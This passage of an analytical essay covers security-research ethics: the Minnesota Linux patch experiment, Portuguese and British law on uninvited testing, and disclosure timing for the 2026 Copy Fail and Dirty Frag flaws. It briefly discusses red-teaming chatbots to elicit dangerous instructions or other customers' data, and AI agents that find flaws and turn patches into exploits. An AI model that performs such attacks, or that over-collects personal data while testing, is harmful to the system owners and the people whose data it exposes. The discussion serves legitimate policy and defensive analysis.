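Tarreau's reply also shows why Apple is a poor precedent. Apple can hire more reviewers if someone embarrasses it, and Morris's defenders could at least say that many owners had neglected flaws they knew about. But the Linux maintainers were short of people, as Wu and Lu themselves wrote, and testing them used up some of their limited time. Tesio may be right that companies that depend on Linux should pay for more reviewing, but the experiment burdened the reviewers instead. Tarreau does go too far in suggesting that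 a known weakness needs no demonstration, because it helps to know how large the weakness is, but the best measurements were those Wu and Lu had taken from old patches.

The researchers admitted that they had wasted the maintainers' time, though reading a few very short patches can't have taken long. The loss of trust created far more work. The developers had to check everything because the group had already lied to them, just as people had to after the break-ins that Spafford described. Part of that work was due to Kroah-Hartman's mistake about the April patches. But he would have had much less reason to suspect Pakki if Pakki's colleagues had not sent flawed patches under false names eight months earlier.

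A strict Kantian would object even if reviewing the patches had taken only one minute. The reviewers thought they were helping a newcomer improve Linux, so they had no chance to refuse to take part in an experiment.

### Who could have consented for Linux

Companies often hire penetration testers to attack them without warning the staff. The testers commonly send employees fake messages to see who clicks on a dangerous link. A reader on LWN compared the Minnesota experiment to these tests because the employees haven't individually agreed to them either. Another reader replied that someone senior has approved such a test and that employees have usually accepted terms of use that allow it.

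The manager who approves the test also sets its limits, knows when it will happen and can stop it. The company pays for the hours its staff lose and receives the results. If an employee panics, somebody he already trusts can tell him it was only a test.

Nobody in Linux can consent to such a test on behalf of everyone who reviews patches. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has the final say over what goes into the main version, and the Technical Advisory Board speaks for the developers in disputes like this one. Either could have received copies of the flawed patches in confidence and made sure that none went in, including the one that got through. They could also have told everyone afterwards which patches were fake, which would have prevented much of the suspicion. But neither employs the volunteers, so neither can agree to the use of their time. Some maintainers are paid to review patches,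 and their employers could agree to the use of those hours, but not of anyone else's time.

In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu said that they should have asked community leaders to approve the study beforehand. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* go further and require the explicit agreement of each person involved in any experiment on developers' behaviour. Under the guidelines, developers who take part have consented to receive patches sent in good faith, but not intentionally flawed ones. Read literally, the guidelines rule out a secret test even if Torvalds approves it.

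Requiring consent could still allow some realistic tests. Researchers could ask maintainers whether they would accept a few flawed patches at unannounced times over the next year, with Torvalds or the board ready to block them. Those who agreed would probably be more watchful than usual, at least for the first few weeks, and may be more careful reviewers to begin with, so the results would make Linux's review process look somewhat better than it is. But if even these reviewers missed most of the flaws, the finding would be hard to dismiss.

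Research ethics also has established rules for studies that advance notice would spoil, as Lu said it would here. René Mayrhofer, one of the four who had complained to the conference, explained on LWN that researchers may deceive participants in very limited cases, where asking for consent would defeat a study of overriding public interest and an independent committee supervises it closely. Wu and Lu had no such supervision when they sent the patches. The conference also criticised them for not properly explaining the study to the participants afterwards.

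The conference thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative. That may be optimistic, because people who know they are in a simulation don't review code as they normally would. Still, a simulation could have used hundreds of patches with no risk of a mistake reaching anyone's phone. That risk matters because users can't all be asked for consent, and no maintainer can accept a planted vulnerability on their behalf.

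### New rules for researchers

The conference decided that its own review had failed as well. It planned to have a standing ethics committee from 2022, which would include people experienced in research on human subjects and could reject a paper whatever its technical merit. Authors and reviewers would tick a box to send a paper to the committee, and approval from a university board would not exempt a paper. The conference judged the Minnesota study by *The Menlo Report* and found that it fell short on consent and on balancing risks against benefits.

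Kohno and colleagues write that by 2023, security conferences were using ethics review boards and authors were discussing ethics in their submissions. They explain that ethics review can't be left to universities alone. American university boards often have the capacity to check only how researchers treat their direct subjects, and they mostly handle other kinds of research. European institutions often have no formal review of research ideas. But conference reviewers see a paper only after the experiment is over, so rejecting it may discourage other researchers but doesn't help the people already deceived.

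Cook (2022), in *[PATCH v3] Documentation/process*, proposed Linux's guidelines for researchers as a direct response to the Minnesota case. They ask researchers to state how they found a problem and which tools they used, and to have a colleague check their first patches privately. If Pakki had done this, Kroah-Hartman might not have mistaken patches from a bad tool for a second experiment.

None of this makes it harder for a spy to plant a vulnerability, because a spy doesn't submit papers to conferences and won't follow the guidelines. Wu and Lu also proposed that contributors promise not to introduce bugs on purpose, which wouldn't hinder a spy either. Their suggestions of better automated checks and more support for maintainers would help more, but they would need funding.

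## Portugal's exemption and Britain's proposed defence for uninvited research

Wu and Lu ran their experiment on Linux without entering anyone's computer. People who enter one uninvited usually commit a crime, and good intentions may only shorten their sentence, as they did for Morris. Portugal and Britain have set out to change this. Since April 2026, Portugal has exempted uninvited research from punishment if the researcher meets a list of conditions. Britain has promised researchers a defence in court but has not yet made it law. Both governments had to decide in advance how much intrusion to excuse when the purpose is good.

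### Portugal's conditions

Under Portugal's Cybercrime Law of 2009, any unauthorised access to a system could be a crime, as the law firm ECIJA explains in *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime*. Decree-Law 125/2025, which mainly implements a European directive on the security of important organisations, added Article 8-A to that law. The decree-law took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). Article 8-A covers two offences, unauthorised access and the interception of data, according to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). Researchers escape punishment only if they meet all of the article's conditions.

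The researcher's only purpose must be to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them. Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* adds that the researcher must not have created the flaw. Without that rule, someone could plant a vulnerability, as Wu and Lu set out to do, then break in and claim to have discovered it.

Researchers must also not act for economic advantage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. Ordinary pay for professional work doesn't count, so an employee of a security company can qualify. MedSec's share of a short seller's profits would count, although MedSec tested equipment it had obtained itself, so it needed an exemption less. The rule removes a motive to exaggerate, but it may also exclude a freelancer who honestly reports a serious flaw but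 hoped for a reward from the start. Bug bounties are safer for researchers because the owner has agreed to the test, and the law also exempts tests done with consent.

The intrusion must be proportionate. Researchers may do only what is necessary to identify the flaw, and they must not interrupt a service, damage or delete data, or cause other harm. Some methods remain punishable whatever the purpose, including flooding a system with traffic, tricking staff, stealing passwords and installing malicious software. The exemption does not cover sabotage or damage to data, which are separate crimes. It would not have protected Welchia's author, even if the wish to patch strangers' computers was sincere, because the worm clogged their networks.

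The last conditions require researchers to respect the protection of personal data and to report the flaw at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* emphasises this reporting duty. Researchers must also keep any data they obtained confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair. Because the deadline depends on the repair, a researcher could apparently hold a stranger's data for a year if the repair takes that long.

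The duty to report is probably the best part of the law. An intruder whom the police catch can always claim that he was going to report the flaw, but a report that arrives before anyone has noticed the intrusion is much stronger evidence of good intent. The report also goes to a public body, so an owner can't hide the flaw as easily as St. Jude hid its experts' warning about the unlock code. However, the exemption itself doesn't require the owner to repair anything, and the owner will still have to check the system, as Spafford said of every break-in. A prompt report makes that check easier, because the owner can compare the researcher's account with the server's records.

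The conditions borrow from both ethical approaches that Kohno and colleagues describe. The proportionality requirement mostly concerns consequences, while the rule on personal data protects a right that a useful discovery can't override. The right motive is necessary but not sufficient, much as in the strict Kantian scheme. How a court will combine these considerations is hard to predict. In VdA's *Cybersecurity law* (2025), the lawyer Inês Antas de Barros supported the aim of making organisations more resilient but warned that applying the law could bring risks.

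### Britain's 1990 Act and the promise of a defence

Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 after two men entered Prestel, an early online service, and got into Prince Philip's mailbox. A jury had convicted them of forgery, but the House of Lords ruled in 1988 that the law on forgery did not fit what they had done. The Act makes it an offence to use a computer to try to reach programs or data when you know you have no authority to do so. The offence does not require damage, and a good motive is no defence.

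An early case of uninvited testing involved Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated through a charity website to victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. He began to suspect that the site was fake, so he altered the web address to see whether he could reach files outside the public pages. The site was genuine, and his test set off its alarm. In 2005 a London judge convicted him and fined him £400, but expressed regret at having to do so.

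Companies have campaigned for years to change the Act. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, the Act in effect criminalises much of the work that firms will need to meet new security duties, and may push them towards foreign suppliers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence (one written into an Act of Parliament) for researchers who meet certain safeguards. The following February the opposition proposed requiring the government to review the need for such a defence within a year (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May the government announced that a National Security Bill would include the reform.

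A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cited people whom officials had briefed on the defence. They said it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and they would have to do the work themselves instead of directing junior staff or automated tools. About 300 people held that accreditation, or 0.4 percent of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector.

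According to The Record, the government fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The Home Office said it had to balance support for research against national security, and that it was still refining the proposal. The fear is reasonable, because a jury has no direct way to see what an intruder intended and could more easily check whether he is on a list of 300 names.

But being on the list is poor evidence of what someone did in a particular case. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objected that rules based on qualifications "criminalise the individual, not the act". Other critics called the accreditation "pay to play", because it would shut out hobbyists, academics and people at small firms, who find many of the flaws that get reported. If the aim is to keep criminals from abusing the defence, Portugal's requirement to report flaws immediately does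 this more directly, and anyone can meet it.

The duty to stop drew a more practical objection. Owners routinely want proof that a flaw is real before they act, and a researcher who has to stop at the first sign of one can't provide it. Suppliers can be slow to act even on a sound report, and will probably take longer if the report says the flaw may not be real. Also, commercial services based abroad already scan the whole internet continuously, so a defence for scanning alone would permit something that happens anyway.

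Industry representatives added that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. This is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from people who want the law changed and rests on an absence of complaints rather than a study. Their evidence that the Act drives work away is similarly limited, because they say that some British firms already send sensitive research through other countries but do not say how many.

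In *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign calls for a workable defence that covers both research on vulnerabilities and the study of attackers. It has proposed that a court should consider whether the likely benefits outweighed the likely harms, and whether the person took reasonable steps to limit the risk, acted in good faith and was competent. This would be fairer to an unaccredited expert than a list of approved researchers, but it would leave her less certain beforehand, since her liberty would depend on how a court later weighed the benefits.

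*UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) described the bill as still "forthcoming" on 3 December 2026, so the final defence could be wider than the one reported in May. Until Parliament passes the bill, the 1990 Act applies to researchers as it did to Cuthbert.

### One record, three records or a thousand

The case of Ines, the programmer who suspected a flaw in her dentist's booking software, shows how differently the two countries' rules work. Suppose the web address of her own page ends in 4071. If she is right about the flaw, she will see another patient's notes when she changes the number to 4072.

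In Portugal, she has a good case if she opens that one page, closes it and immediately reports the flaw to the dentist and the national centre. She could not know that this server lacked the check until it returned something it should have withheld. Installing a trial copy at home would not have told her whether her dentist's server, which might run a different version, exposed its patients, though a strict judge might say she should have done that instead of intruding.

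Personal data is the greater difficulty. European law treats unauthorised access to personal data as a breach and gives health data extra protection. On a strict reading, Ines loses the exemption as soon as 4072 appears on her screen. But the duty to delete data would make little sense if researchers could never obtain any, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the law allows a brief glimpse. She can avoid most of the problem by asking a friend who uses the same dentist for his number and consent. If she can open his page from her account, she has proved the flaw without reading a stranger's notes.

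The friend's consent would not help Ines much in Britain. He can agree to her reading his notes, but the dentist controls access to the server. If she had mistyped the number by accident, she would have committed no offence, because she did not mean to reach anything she had no authority to see. Typing it again to check what had happened would be an offence under the 1990 Act. The reported defence would not protect her either, since she has no accreditation and opening a patient's page is not really scanning.

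Even an accredited researcher would find the duty to stop hard to apply here. A scanner can often recognise a well-known flaw from the version of the software a server runs, without exploiting it. But a researcher can detect a missing check on who may see a page only by seeing a page she shouldn't, so identifying the flaw and confirming it are the same act. If the defence excludes that act, no one can lawfully find this kind of flaw uninvited. The reported version of the defence might well protect an accredited person who scanned thousands of websites, roughly as PunkSpider did, but leave a patient who checked one number open to prosecution.

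Opening three records is harder to judge in Portugal. Ines might say that the first page could have been a made-up example, or belonged to a relative whose records the dentist had linked to hers. That could justify opening a second, but only if the first was ambiguous. By the third, she is reading someone's medical notes to confirm what she already knows. Article 8-A doesn't set a number of records, so she would have to explain what she learned from each additional page. In Britain, opening the second and third pages would only make her position worse.

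Collecting a thousand records would be punishable in both countries. One page is enough to show that the check is missing, and even if Ines wants to show that the flaw affects everybody, the dentist can count his own patients. In a similar case in 2010, two men in the United States found that AT&T's website would reveal an iPad owner's email address to anyone who put the device's number in the web address. They ran a program that collected about 114,000 addresses, although the first few had already proved the flaw and the rest mainly drew more publicity. One of the men, Andrew Auernheimer, was sentenced to 41 months in prison, but an appeal court overturned his conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state.

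### A prosecutor's policy in the United States

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which a jury had convicted Morris. The policy covers people who enter a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who work in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It excludes people who look for flaws to extort money from the owners. Ines would probably qualify if she obtained one record, but probably not if she obtained a thousand. The policy still seems to be in force, since British companies were citing the United States as a less restrictive country in May 2026, though that is indirect evidence. It protects her less than a statute would, because the department can withdraw it without Congress and a defendant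 can't rely on it in court if a prosecutor ignores it. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws, or stop the system's owner from suing her. British researchers already have a similar but vaguer assurance. One told The Record that a senior police officer had said not to worry about having entered a criminal's network, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers objected that nobody can buy insurance or instruct colleagues on the basis of such a remark.

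### Whether the rules cover AI models

All three sets of rules concern security flaws and access to computers, but much testing of AI models involves neither. Someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, or shows that it treats job applicants unfairly, has usually logged in to her own account and typed questions. She may have broken the company's terms of use, but she has not obviously accessed a computer without permission, so an exemption from the crime of unauthorised access gives her little protection. The company can still close her account or sue her, and her main protection is whatever the company has promised testers.

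A test that makes the chatbot reveal another customer's conversation is closer to what Ines did. Portugal's exemption could apply, on the same conditions and with the same doubt about personal data. The American policy could also apply, because the tester would be investigating a security flaw. Britain's reported defence would not apply, because the test is not scanning.

The rules also fit poorly when AI does the testing. The Record reports that the British proposals did not account for AI agents, which many companies now use to look for vulnerabilities autonomously. An accredited person who must carry out tests personally may lose the defence by handing them to an agent, even if she watches every step. Computer Weekly quotes a supporter of reform who argues that the 1990 Act was never designed for testing at machine speed, and that attackers face no such restraint.

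An agent's speed is also a reason for caution. If Ines told an agent to check whether her dentist's website was secure, it could open a thousand records before she had read the first. Portugal's rule on proportion could deal with this sensibly, because a court could consider whether she had told the agent to stop after one page. But the court would have to decide whether forgetting to give that instruction counts against her as much as choosing to open the pages herself.

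## Two Linux flaws of spring 2026 and the question of when to publish

Portugal's exemption requires researchers to report a flaw at once but does not say when the public should be told. Two Linux flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, revived the argument over that timing in the spring of 2026. Researchers found both without breaking into anyone's system, because anyone can download Linux and test it on their own computer. They reported the flaws privately first, but in both cases a working exploit was public before many users could install a patch.

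### Copy Fail and five weeks of secrecy

Most users get Linux from a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which packages the kernel with other software. When the kernel's developers fix a flaw, each distribution still has to add the patch to its own versions and deliver it to users.

On 23 March 2026 the security company Theori told the Linux kernel's security team about the flaw it later named Copy Fail. Anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine could use it to take complete control. It was dangerous on servers shared by many customers, or where an intruder had already stolen a password, though it did not let outsiders in by itself. Theori (2026) announced that its AI tool, Xint Code, had identified the flaw in one hour, and that 732 bytes of code, about the length of a short paragraph, could exploit it on every distribution since 2017. Theori had a product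 to promote, and the hour excludes the work of its researcher Taeyang Lee, who had worked out where to look, but people had overlooked the flaw for nine years.

Theori published the flaw and a working exploit on 29 April, 37 days after reporting it. CyberScoop reports that the major distributions had already issued patches, but *Linux bitten by second severe vulnerability in as many weeks* reports that users had none. The second account seems closer to the truth. The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in their public code, and they knew how serious it was because Theori had given them a working exploit. But Theori's Brian Pak said the company had since learned that such details don't automatically reach the distributions (quoted in James, 2026, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*). Borecraft (2026) reports that Microsoft's patch for the version of Linux that runs inside Windows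 was planned for 12 May, almost two weeks after publication.

The distributions needed time to prepare, but apparently nobody had told them about the flaw, so a longer embargo would not have helped them. Theori could have told them itself, through the private mailing list they run for such warnings.

CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws under attack on 1 May, two days after publication, and gave federal agencies until 15 May to install patches. Borecraft adds that Microsoft had seen people testing the exploit and expected more attacks. The timing suggests that Theori's publication helped the attackers, though some of them may already have known about the flaw.

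### Dirty Frag and the broken embargo

Copy Fail prompted Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar flaws. He found two in the parts of the kernel that handle network traffic and combined them into an attack he called Dirty Frag. It had the same effect as Copy Fail and worked even on machines whose owners had switched off the component responsible for Copy Fail.

In *Dirty Frag*, Laovakul and Pawanawiwat reconstruct what happened next. On 29 and 30 April, Kim reported the flaws privately to the kernel's security team. He also posted patches to a public mailing list, because developers review changes to that part of Linux in the open and hope that nobody will notice a security fix among the ordinary ones. On 7 May, he gave the distributions the details in confidence. They agreed on a five-day embargo, on the understanding that Kim would publish everything if somebody else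 published an exploit first. Somebody published an exploit for one of the two flaws that same day. According to Kim's own *Dirty Frag*, he then released his full account and the combined exploit at the distributions' request.

Kim blamed "an unrelated third party", as Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports, but gave no name, and journalists' accounts differed. The Record reported that nobody knew who it was. Tom's Hardware guessed that criminals were already using the exploit. *Linux bitten by second severe vulnerability in as many weeks* called the exploit leaked, which suggests that someone who knew about it in confidence disclosed it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* attributed it to people who had independently discovered the same kind of flaw.

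There is a better explanation on the Linux security mailing list. On the evening of 7 May, a researcher who goes by SiCk wrote there that he had built an exploit from the public patch and posted it that day. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, says he knew nothing of the embargo and had never seen Kim's work. He knew what to look for because another researcher, Brad Spengler, had already remarked in public that the patch resembled the one for Copy Fail. SiCk apologised to Kim. James (2026), replying in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, thanked SiCk for correcting the record.

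SiCk had an obvious reason to deny leaking a secret, but his account is easy to believe because the patch he names was public and was all he needed. It is still an inference that he was Kim's third party. The flaw and the date match, but SiCk claimed only that his exploit was at least one of those in circulation.

If he was, SiCk found the flaw by reading the patch, and nobody broke the embargo or rediscovered the flaw independently. Under the rules of the distributions' private list, a flaw normally counts as public once its patch is in a public repository, but there is an exception for the Linux kernel. The exception gives distributions time to prepare, but it can also lead them to hold back a patch that any attacker can read. Kim could have avoided much of the trouble by telling the distributions on 30 April, when he posted his patches, instead of a week later.

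### Whether Kim should have released his exploit

Laovakul and Pawanawiwat go too far when they conclude that there was nothing left to protect once the third party had published. The third party's exploit used only one of the two flaws, and Ubuntu's settings often blocked it. Kim's combined exploit used the second flaw to get around those settings. A patch for the second flaw had been on the public list since 29 April, and a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from it, but as far as anyone has reported, no exploit for that flaw was public until Kim released his.

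Readers argued about this in the forum thread *Dirtyfrag*, started by the user flipped. One objected that Kim didn't have to publish a working exploit just because the embargo had failed. Others replied that attackers could easily write their own, and that owners need an exploit to check that their defences work.

Kim had good reason to publish a warning at once. Owners could block both flaws by switching off three components of the kernel, but only if they knew which ones. Some owners had already switched off the component behind Copy Fail and thought they were safe, and they learned from the warning that they were not. But an owner can check whether a component is off without attacking the machine. Kim and the distributions could have published the instructions that day and held back the combined exploit for a few more days. Testing would have been somewhat less accurate, but less skilled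 attackers would have had to wait or find help.

### When patches arrived and attacks began

AlmaLinux, one of the smaller distributions, had patched kernels ready on 7 May, while Ubuntu, Red Hat, Debian and others took longer. On 8 May Greg Kroah-Hartman, the developer who had banned the University of Minnesota, wrote in *Dirty Frag* (Greg KH, 2026) that the latest stable kernels fixed the first flaw but no released version fixed the second.

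Microsoft said the same day that it had seen limited attacks that might involve either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. The Decoder reported this as confirmed exploitation of Dirty Frag within 24 hours, which is more than Microsoft had established.

A third flaw, known as Fragnesia, followed on 13 May. Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, passed on an analysis in which Kim argued that the patch for the first Dirty Frag flaw had accidentally opened it. The FDA had worried about the same danger when St. Jude hurried out new software for its heart monitors. But Kim dates the faulty patch to 5 May, two days before anyone published an exploit, so the broken embargo can't have caused the mistake. On 21 May Kim announced that developers had accepted a patch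 for the remaining published variants into the networking code (Solar Designer, *Linux kernel*, 2026). The patch still had to reach the distributions and then their users.

### The arguments for publishing at once and for waiting

Supporters of full disclosure argue first that it lets owners protect themselves. With Dirty Frag, owners could do this by switching off three components, if they could manage without them. But two of the components handle encrypted connections, and a company that used these to link its offices had to choose between losing the link and staying exposed. Most home users would not have known how to switch off any of the three.

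A second argument is that publicity forces makers to act. The distributions acted quickly after 7 May, but many of them had not known about the flaws before then, so a private message a week earlier might have worked just as well. The developers repairing the second flaw already knew about it, and they still needed two more weeks, during which a working exploit was public. Pressure helps most when a maker can repair a flaw but would rather not, as seems to have been the case with St. Jude, and much less when a maintainer is already working on the repair.

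Full disclosure also does less harm if attackers already know about the flaw. How likely that is depends on how often several people find the same flaw, so anyone making an honest case for secrecy has to estimate that rate.

The argument for waiting is that a published exploit helps every attacker at once, while defenders still have to write, test, deliver and install a patch. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a participant, ROI AI, who argued that private reports let open-source teams "deal with the issues more on their timeline", while publishing them adds pressure and helps attackers. This is a good argument for giving maintainers some time, but it doesn't show how much, and a maker can use the same argument to avoid the expense of a repair.

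### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

The law professor Peter Swire proposed a more general way to decide in a 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) suggested revisiting Swire's model now that AI can find flaws. Swire compares how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. This gives four situations, which he names after the kinds of information or communities they resemble. The table adds a simple example of each.

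| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a street map | Open source: a flaw that attackers know and owners can repair |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: details of a new fraud, useful to banks and to other fraudsters |

Publishing makes sense in the open-source case, and secrecy makes sense in the military one. In the information-sharing case, it makes sense to tell the defenders and try to keep the attackers from finding out, which is the purpose of an embargo.

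Swire also explains why secrecy usually protects computers less well than it protects forts. A covered pit may stop the first soldier who runs at the wall, but the soldiers behind him will go around it. The pit is most useful if the enemy attacks rarely, learns little from each attempt and can't pass on what it learns, or if the defenders can move the pit between attacks. Software attackers can try thousands of times with little effort, study a copy at home and tell one another what worked.

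The model is useful for Dirty Frag because it applies to each piece of information separately. On 7 May, the names of the three components helped defenders a lot and gave attackers little that they couldn't read in the public patches. The combined exploit was more useful to attackers than the names were, and less useful to defenders. Whether to share a piece of information also depends on timing. Before Kim posted his patches, the location of the flaws was worth sharing only with defenders, but keeping it secret offered much less protection once the patches were public.

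AI makes hidden flaws easier to find, so publishing one gives attackers less information they couldn't have found themselves. But this favours publication only if defenders can respond. If nobody can patch a heart implant, as in Kohno and colleagues' thought experiment, a published exploit still greatly helps an unskilled attacker and does little for the patient. Swire's model doesn't measure either effect, so people can accept the model and still disagree about when to publish.

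### Deadlines and the odds of rediscovery

A deadline is a compromise between the two sides, since it gives the maker time to prepare a patch but doesn't let it keep the flaw secret forever. The best-known deadline is the 90 days allowed by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under rules it set in 2021 and kept in a July 2025 revision, if the maker issues a patch within 90 days, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90, although a maker that is nearly finished can ask for two more weeks. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. The 2025 revision added a trial in which Project Zero announces which product has a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker, without saying what the flaw is.

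The distributions' private list allows a much shorter embargo, of at most 14 days. That is reasonable because the distributions usually have to adapt an existing patch, whereas Project Zero's deadline has to allow time to write one.

How risky it is to wait depends partly on independent rediscovery. Suppose that other people find a flaw at an average rate of r per day, that the rate stays constant, and that each finder works independently. The chance that at least one of them has found it after T days is then

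1 − e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. The second term, e^(−rT), is the chance that nobody else has found it yet.

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-days and their exploits, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year. At a constant rate, that is about 1.4 percent in 90 days. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of reported bugs to estimate a rate of 15 to 20 percent a year, or about 4 to 5 percent in 90 days. On either estimate, a researcher could usually wait 90 days without anyone else finding the flaw.

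A case from 2026 leads to a very different answer. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported that an online shop let people complete purchases without paying. According to The Decoder, he was the eleventh person to report this in six weeks. Ten people had therefore found the flaw in the 42 days after the first finder, or about 0.24 a day. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds it is about 21 percent within one day and 70 percent within five, and it is practically certain within 90.

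But we can't infer from Anand's case how often this happens, because people write about a flaw with eleven finders and not about one that only they found. Even a survey of everyone who reports flaws would overstate the frequency. If 90 of 100 flaws have one finder each and the other ten have eleven each, 110 of the 200 reports concern those ten. More than half of the reporters would learn that ten other people had found the same flaw, although this is true of only one flaw in ten.

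The shop's flaw was also easier to find than most. Anyone could test the website, and a way to get goods for free is an obvious thing to look for. Several of the finders may have given similar AI tools similar instructions, in which case they were not really working independently. A difficult flaw deep in the Linux kernel could have a far lower rate of rediscovery.

Older estimates may also now be too low. Counts of reports leave out people who find a flaw and keep quiet. AI has made searching easier, and a discovery in one place can prompt many people to look nearby. Kaufman's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) points out that another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws only nine hours after Kim. That flaw had been in Linux since 2017. At a constant rate, two reports within nine hours would have been an extraordinary coincidence,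 but Theori had just shown everyone where to look. The formula therefore needs a higher rate after someone publishes a similar flaw.

A second person who finds the flaw may be harmless. Suppose that one finder in 20 is malicious, a figure chosen only for illustration. Even at the rate of rediscovery in Anand's case, the chance that a malicious person finds the flaw is then about 6 percent during a five-day embargo and about 66 percent during a 90-day one. Publishing an exploit on the first day makes it available to every malicious person. So a high rate of rediscovery is a strong argument against a long embargo, but a much weaker one against a short embargo that ends with a patch.

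### From a patch to an exploit in 30 minutes

Anand also tested how quickly an attacker could turn a patch into an attack. He took newly published patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and used a language model to write a working exploit in 30 minutes. Such work used to take skilled people days, according to The Decoder.

Anand is an experienced security researcher, and his exploit could only crash a test application, which is less serious than taking control of it. React's developers had also announced that the patches fixed security flaws, so he didn't have to find them among thousands of ordinary changes.

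Kaufman tried that step on three AI models. When he gave them the patch for the first Dirty Frag flaw with its description, all three identified it as a security repair. Without the description, one classified it as definitely a security repair, one as probably and one as probably not. He ran each test once and tested no harmless patches for comparison, so the models may tend to label any patch a security repair. Newer models have since replaced all three. SiCk's exploit is better evidence that the quiet approach is failing, since he recognised a real patch as a security repair and built a working attack from it, with help from Spengler's remark. He didn't say whether he used AI.

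These examples offer more evidence about the time after a patch than about the time before it. If an attacker can turn a patch into an exploit within an hour, a company that installs updates once a month is exposed for most of that month, whether the embargo before the patch lasted five days or 90. Project Zero's extra 30 days also protect users less than they used to, because attackers no longer have to wait for the technical details. The delay may still hinder attackers who can't get an exploit to work without those details.

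### Whether the 90-day norm is dead

Anand concluded that the 90-day norm is dead. According to The Decoder's summary, he advises makers to treat every critical flaw as an emergency as soon as it is reported, researchers to push for shorter deadlines, and administrators to install patches immediately instead of waiting for a monthly update.

He is right that a researcher can no longer assume that nobody else knows. But he cites Dirty Frag as an embargo that ended early because of independent discovery, and SiCk's message suggests that the cause was a public patch. For flaws like that one, a shorter deadline would matter less than keeping the patch private until the distributions are ready, or telling the distributions as soon as the patch is public.

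Maintainers had been having a similar argument since late April. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher found with AI, and to stop embargoing such flaws. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" because of the volume of reports. He agreed with another participant that anyone who publishes a flaw found with AI should at least use the AI to suggest a patch.

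Dahlman (2026) replied in the same discussion that giving up embargoes wouldn't reduce the work or get repairs in place. It would interrupt maintainers more often and slow them down, so he wanted to reserve public alarms for real emergencies. He also thought it mattered how a researcher had found the flaw, because many people will soon find a flaw that a free AI model can find on a home computer, while fewer are likely to repeat a search that cost an AI company tens of thousands of dollars.

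Dahlman's distinction is more useful than a single deadline for every flaw. A maintainer could give priority to flaws that cheap tools find and allow more time for the others, although searches get cheaper as models improve. His point about interruptions is convincing for a small team, which can't write patches any faster just because more people are watching. But secrecy also hurts such a team. Kaufman notes that an embargo limits who can help with a repair and can make a flaw seem less urgent than it is. Publishing a difficult flaw might bring help to a well-known project with many capable volunteers, while a project with one tired maintainer is more likely to get questions than help.

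Kaufman favours very short embargoes, which would get even shorter as AI helps defenders write and test patches. This fits the arithmetic if a patch is ready when the embargo ends. If the patch is late, even a day's warning lets a distribution assign someone to the problem and prepare instructions for its users.

A deadline doesn't help much if nobody has time to write the patch. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws with AI, exposed this shortage on a much larger scale. Melissa Hathaway, in the article that Schneier's readers were discussing, calls for faster repairs, large-scale coordination of patches and sustained investment in tools that repair flaws automatically. Fragnesia is a reason to test such tools carefully, because when a patch closes one flaw and opens another, users have to install a second patch while attackers study the first.

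## Project Glasswing and the disclosure of flaws found by AI

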